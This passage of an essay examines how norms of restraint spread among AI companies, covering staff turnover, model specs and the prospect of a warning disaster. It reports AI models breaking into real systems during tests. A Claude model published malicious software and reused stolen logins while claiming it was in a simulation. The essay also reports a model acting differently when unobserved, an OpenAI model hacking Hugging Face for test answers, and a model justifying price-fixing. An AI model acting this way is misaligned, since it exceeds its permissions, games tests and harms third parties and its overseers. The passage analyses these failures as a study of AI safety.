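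Recruitment could spread a norm between companies. Amodei says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He is not a neutral witness, and a company that copies a practice to attract staff is complying with the norm without internalizing it. Competition for staff can also weaken a norm if candidates prefer the company that moves fastest or pays best.

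Staff turnover can spread a norm to one company while diluting it at another. Suppose 70% of one company's 1,000 employees believe in restraint, compared with 30% of a rival's 1,000. The first company fills every vacancy with newcomers, 40% of whom believe in restraint, and nobody changes their mind.

| What happens | Support at the first company | Support at the rival |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70% | 30% |
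| 200 typical employees move to the rival | 64% | 37% |
| 200 supporters of restraint move to the rival | 58% | 42% |
| 200 supporters of restraint leave the industry | 58% | 30% |
| Nobody leaves, but the first company doubles in size | 55% | 30% |

Rapid growth dilutes the norm most in this example, and AI companies have grown very fast. A company could offset this by persuading its newcomers, particularly those still in their formative years. Moving supporters to the rival might be worth some dilution at the company they leave, because the least worried company is the most likely to take a dangerous risk. Leaving the industry in protest doesn't change opinion inside either company, though it might alarm the public or embarrass the employer.

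Executives decide what the company builds, however sincerely the staff believe in restraint. But executives have to listen to employees who are hard to replace, so the staff have considerable influence until AI can do the research.

### Restraint trained into AI systems

AI companies replace their models within months, so a company that could reliably train restraint into its models would not have to wait for a human generation to pass. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized it around five values: faithfulness to what people intend, which is the foundation, limiting harm, being honest and open, helping people make their own choices, and caring about those affected. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use good judgment in situations their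 instructions don't cover.

OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully meet the new Spec. It is looking for training methods that would help them internalize the Spec's principles, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

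Microsoft published a 37-page draft code for its own models in September. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code should guide model development from 2027. The code requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Nobody can yet tell how well it works, because Microsoft has not used the draft in training.

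There is already evidence that trained restraint can fail. That September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but because of a configuration mistake, they did.

In the most serious incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in the public repository that supplies most Python programs. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic's researchers then reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm but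 mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic calls the two main problems recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. American officials did something similar after 2001 when they redefined torture instead of openly rejecting the ban on it. In an earlier business test, another Claude model found reasons to fix prices, although it had described price-fixing as unethical. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. These models didn't show the consistency that people who study internalization look for between what someone professes and what she does under temptation, whether or not anyone is watching.

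The incidents were rare, and Anthropic had switched off safeguards it normally ships with its models. After searching about 481 million transcripts, it found no other case as serious. The models kept to the tasks they had been given and didn't try to hide what they had done. But the models probably had little to gain by breaking into anything in most of those transcripts, so the transcripts are weak evidence of restraint. Failures were more common in tests where the models had something to gain. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 test runs by the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

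When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two later models. Anthropic suspects that improved training explains the drop, although it found no single cause of the original problem. The later models acted harmfully only after writing, this time correctly, that they were in a simulation, so it is hard to know what they would do outside one.

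Whether training could ever produce internalization depends partly on what the word means. By the standard used for states, which have no feelings, an AI model would have internalized a norm if it reliably avoided the forbidden option even when taking it would help complete a task, whether or not the model felt obliged. None of the models in Anthropic's tests met that standard, but a drop from 80% to 30% shows that training can change models' behavior far faster than generational turnover changes people.

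Speed also makes such restraint easy to undo. OpenAI writes the Model Spec and trains its models to respect the boundaries it sets, while developers and users direct the models within those boundaries, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A company could rewrite such a document in an afternoon and train its next model on the new version.

Trained restraint does not bind the people who do the training. A model that faithfully serves human intent and accepts human control may be safer to use, but it could also help its developers build superintelligence if they want to. A company could train its models to refuse to improve themselves without supervision. This would stop a lone employee from starting such a project, but executives could still go ahead by first removing the restraint, perhaps with help from staff who might object. Someone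 outside the company would need the power to check what it trains its models to do, and the restraint would again depend on a law or a norm among people.

### Waiting for a disaster

Small accidents have already changed how AI companies work. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. Willison (2026) writes that this led Anthropic to check the logs of 141,006 of its own test runs, where it found three of its four incidents. Anthropic has since added monitoring, tightened security around its tests and cited the incidents as a reason to support slower AI development.

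A larger accident might persuade far more people, because adults would experience the danger directly instead of only hearing arguments about it, and the whole world would see the same event at once. Revulsion at gas warfare in the First World War led to the Geneva Protocol within seven years of the armistice. Governments might agree on rules for AI even faster if the damage were recent and every large country felt threatened.

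A shock can also weaken a restraint. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials abandoned their norm against torture because they were afraid. If a foreign rival's AI caused a disaster, a frightened government might decide to build more powerful systems of its own, as the Soviet Union sped up its work on an atomic bomb after Hiroshima. People may also draw a narrower lesson than campaigners hope. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet, so a company could reasonably conclude that it only needs to isolate its tests better.

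The accident would also have to come at the right time and be the right size, and the first serious one might be irreversible. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of an accident that is alarming enough to change people's minds but small enough to recover from. If AI can replace a company's researchers in four years, the chance of at least one such accident before then is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Over fourteen years, it would be 77%.

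Anyone who counts on a disaster has an awkward reason to hope for one, and less reason to prevent the accidents that might serve as warnings. Campaigners can prepare without hoping for a disaster if they draft a rule in advance, agree how to check compliance and find governments willing to propose it, so that officials who want to act after an accident won't have to start from nothing.
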